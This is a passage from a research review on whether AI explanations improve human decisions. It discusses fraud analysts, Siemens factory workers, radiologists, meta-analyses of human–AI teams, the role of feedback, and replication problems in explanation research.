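Explanations still made the analysts more confident in their decisions. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They rated the random and irrelevant explanations much lower for information quality, so they could tell good explanations from bad ones, but this had no visible effect on their performance.

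The conditions came in a fixed order, with the real explanations after the score. Practice should therefore have favoured the explanations, which makes the lack of any benefit more convincing. A larger problem is that the study had only three analysts, the retailer's entire staff for this job. The results are informative about that office, but analysts elsewhere may react differently. Even these three described different reactions in interviews. One stopped using explanations that made no sense, while another carefully checked each one.

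### Factory workers and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, found clear benefits from explainable AI in two other jobs. Workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one. Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the image areas that influenced the score. The researchers repeated the factory task with people from Amazon Mechanical Turk.

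The table shows the results with the score alone and then with the heatmap. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of defective boards (or X-rays with lesions) that people caught and the percentage of normal ones they passed.

| Score alone → with heatmap | Factory workers | Online workers, same task | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22 → 26 | 151 → 137 | 61 → 52 |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% → 96.3% | 81.4% → 87.6% | 79.1% → 83.8% |
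| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% → 98.6% | 92.9% → 95.2% | 72.4% → 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% → 96.9% | 65.8% → 79.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| Seconds per image | 5.01 → 4.88 | 4.61 → 4.50 | 10.71 → 10.29 |

Balanced accuracy improved significantly in all three groups (p ≤ 0.01), but speed did not differ significantly. The times are averages of each person's median time.

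The researchers excluded six factory workers who failed to finish within 35 minutes, five of the 28 assigned no heatmaps and one of the 28 assigned them. Because most of these slow workers had no heatmaps, the heatmaps may have saved more time than the table suggests, although chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 19% of the time. The gain in accuracy is similar with all 56 workers included, at 8.1 points instead of 7.7.

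Senoner and colleagues write that explanations help people both to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Their evidence for the second benefit is weak. The AI's published error rates imply that it was wrong on only 5 of the 200 circuit boards. Workers with heatmaps overruled an average of 4.8 of these errors, and workers without them 4.3. Workers with heatmaps also followed about ten more correct predictions than those without. The AI was also wrong on five X-rays, and radiologists with heatmaps overruled slightly fewer of these errors than radiologists without them. The heatmaps therefore helped mainly by stopping people from rejecting correct predictions.

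The radiologists' results also depend on the measure. The AI alone was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, while radiologists with heatmaps were right on about 39. But these radiologists found 90% of the X-rays with lesions and the AI found only 71%, and finding lesions probably matters more to patients than overall accuracy. Heatmaps reduced false alarms but did not help radiologists find more of the X-rays with lesions, since those with the score alone found just as many.

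### Why heatmaps helped and lists of inputs didn't

Expertise is an unlikely reason, because all these experiments included professionals. The factory task is also one of the few direct tests of whether results from online workers carry over to people who do the job, and in this case the results were similar. Heatmaps raised the defect detection rate by 11.3 percentage points among online workers and 11.0 among factory workers.

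A more likely reason is that a heatmap is easy to check. The screen also shows a picture of a faultless board, so a worker can compare the highlighted spot with it and see whether a part is missing. A fraud analyst who reads that the billing address raised the score still can't tell whether the customer stole the card. To find out, someone might have to call the customer, as the senior analysts do.

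The quality of the advice differed too. The factory AI was right on 97.5% of the boards, so workers gained a lot by trusting it more. The fraud analysts saw only orders for which the model's predictions were uncertain, so the explanations had little reliable advice to support.

In the 2021 experiment, LIME also used only 34 of the 111 available inputs, and one input appeared in about 90% of its explanations. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) points out that explanations which keep highlighting the same input probably do little to distinguish fraudulent orders from legitimate ones.

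Information about the task may be more useful than information about the model. Chen and Talwalkar, who worked on the later fraud experiment, also describe a test in which people matched scientific papers with suitable reviewers. Highlights from popular explanation methods made people more confident but significantly worse at the task. People made better decisions when similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's profile were highlighted, which gave them no information about the model, than they did with those methods or with no highlights. ADESSE's demand map also gives taxi players information about the task.

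Differences in study design could also explain some of the contrast. Senoner and colleagues compared randomly assigned groups, whereas the fraud results depend on three people. The 2022 experiment had about 75 fraudulent orders per condition, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

### Pooled results

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation among participants. ADESSE's 8-point advantage in the taxi game corresponds to a g of about 0.5.

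People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). In the taxi game, a difference of 0.23 would be between 3 and 4 points. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less emphasis on explanations and study other factors, such as how to divide the work between people and AI.

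Meta-analyses that focus on explanations don't contradict this. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) pooled experiments on classification tasks. People performed better with explained AI support, but the explanations were not the decisive reason, and the size of the benefit varied with the studies' risk of bias. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compares explained AI support with unaided decisions across 4,589 participants, so any benefit includes that of the advice itself.

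### Feedback and learning

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026, first posted December 2025) offer a possible reason for these disappointing averages in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined all 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice and without being told the right answers, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

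| Results from conditions with explanations | Number of results | Hedges' g compared with the better of human or AI alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback on the right answers | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, but the evidence is still weak. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and only 10 of the 74 papers had any condition with feedback. None of those 10 varied feedback experimentally, so the experiments with feedback may also have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers themselves describe their results as correlational.

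If they are right, the fraud experiments may have underestimated how much explanations can help at work. The analysts said that in their real job they get regular feedback on their performance and on specific mistakes, which they did not get during the 2022 experiment. Taxi players saw their points after every move, which gave them some feedback but didn't show what another move would have earned.

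### What an average can hide

Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation in how human-AI combinations compared with the better of the two alone came from real differences between the pooled experiments, not chance. An average can hide such differences. Averaging the factory and fraud results, for example, would suggest a modest benefit that neither group of professionals experienced.

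The comparison of results with and without explanations is also indirect, because the results come partly from different experiments with different tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human–AI combinations did especially badly when the AI was much better than people (g = −0.54). If researchers mostly add explanations in such cases, explanations would look useless even if each one helped a little. An experiment that randomly adds an explanation to the same advice avoids this problem.

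They included only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and both together. The experiments with the taxi, factory workers and radiologists would not have qualified, because none of them had a group without AI.

The main limitation for games is that about 85% of the pooled results come from tasks where people choose among fixed options, mostly in separate cases such as classifying an image. When cases are separate, a person who rejects one good recommendation out of twelve loses one right answer, whichever case it was. In the taxi game, the same mistake might send the driver to a district with no passengers and lose several fares. It might also lose none, because the adviser makes its next recommendation from wherever the taxi ends up. An explanation that persuades people to accept one more good recommendation could therefore help much more or much less in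 a game than in the pooled experiments.

The factory results may not apply to games either. A heatmap can show immediately that a circuit board is defective, but nothing in the taxi's current cell shows that driving east will lead to a higher reward half an hour later.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of published medical studies, reports that people performed better with AI help than without it in 76 of 87 comparisons. Explanations had mixed effects, as did telling users how certain the AI was. Counting results this way ignores the size and quality of the studies, but the pattern is similar to that in the meta-analyses.

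### Repeating the experiments

Nava Tintarev, whose earlier work separated the aims of explanations in recommender systems, said at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in spring 2025 that few researchers repeat experiments on explanations. Tintarev described a series of replications with software that makes recommendations to groups, and named the baseline, the choice of a within- or between-subject design and the difficulty of the task as important decisions. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) summarise the seminar's talks and discussions in *Explainability in Focus*.

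Inconsistent measures make experiments harder to compare. At the same seminar, Timo Speith presented preliminary results from a review of 160 publications, in which researchers had proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explanations, often with overlapping names. Participants worked on designs that other researchers could reuse, with examples from medicine, hiring and intensive care. They recommended measuring both how well users think they understand a system and how well they actually do.

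Adding the AI's score made the analysts less accurate in the first fraud experiment but more accurate in the repetition. Amarasinghe and colleagues had good reasons for making their experiment more realistic, but they changed the fraud rate, the available choices and the number of orders all at once, so nobody can tell which change reversed the result.

A game experiment is easier to repeat than a workplace experiment, which requires professionals to take time away from their jobs. If researchers publish the software and the exact episodes, another team can repeat the experiment with only the baseline changed, or with taxi drivers instead of students and office workers.
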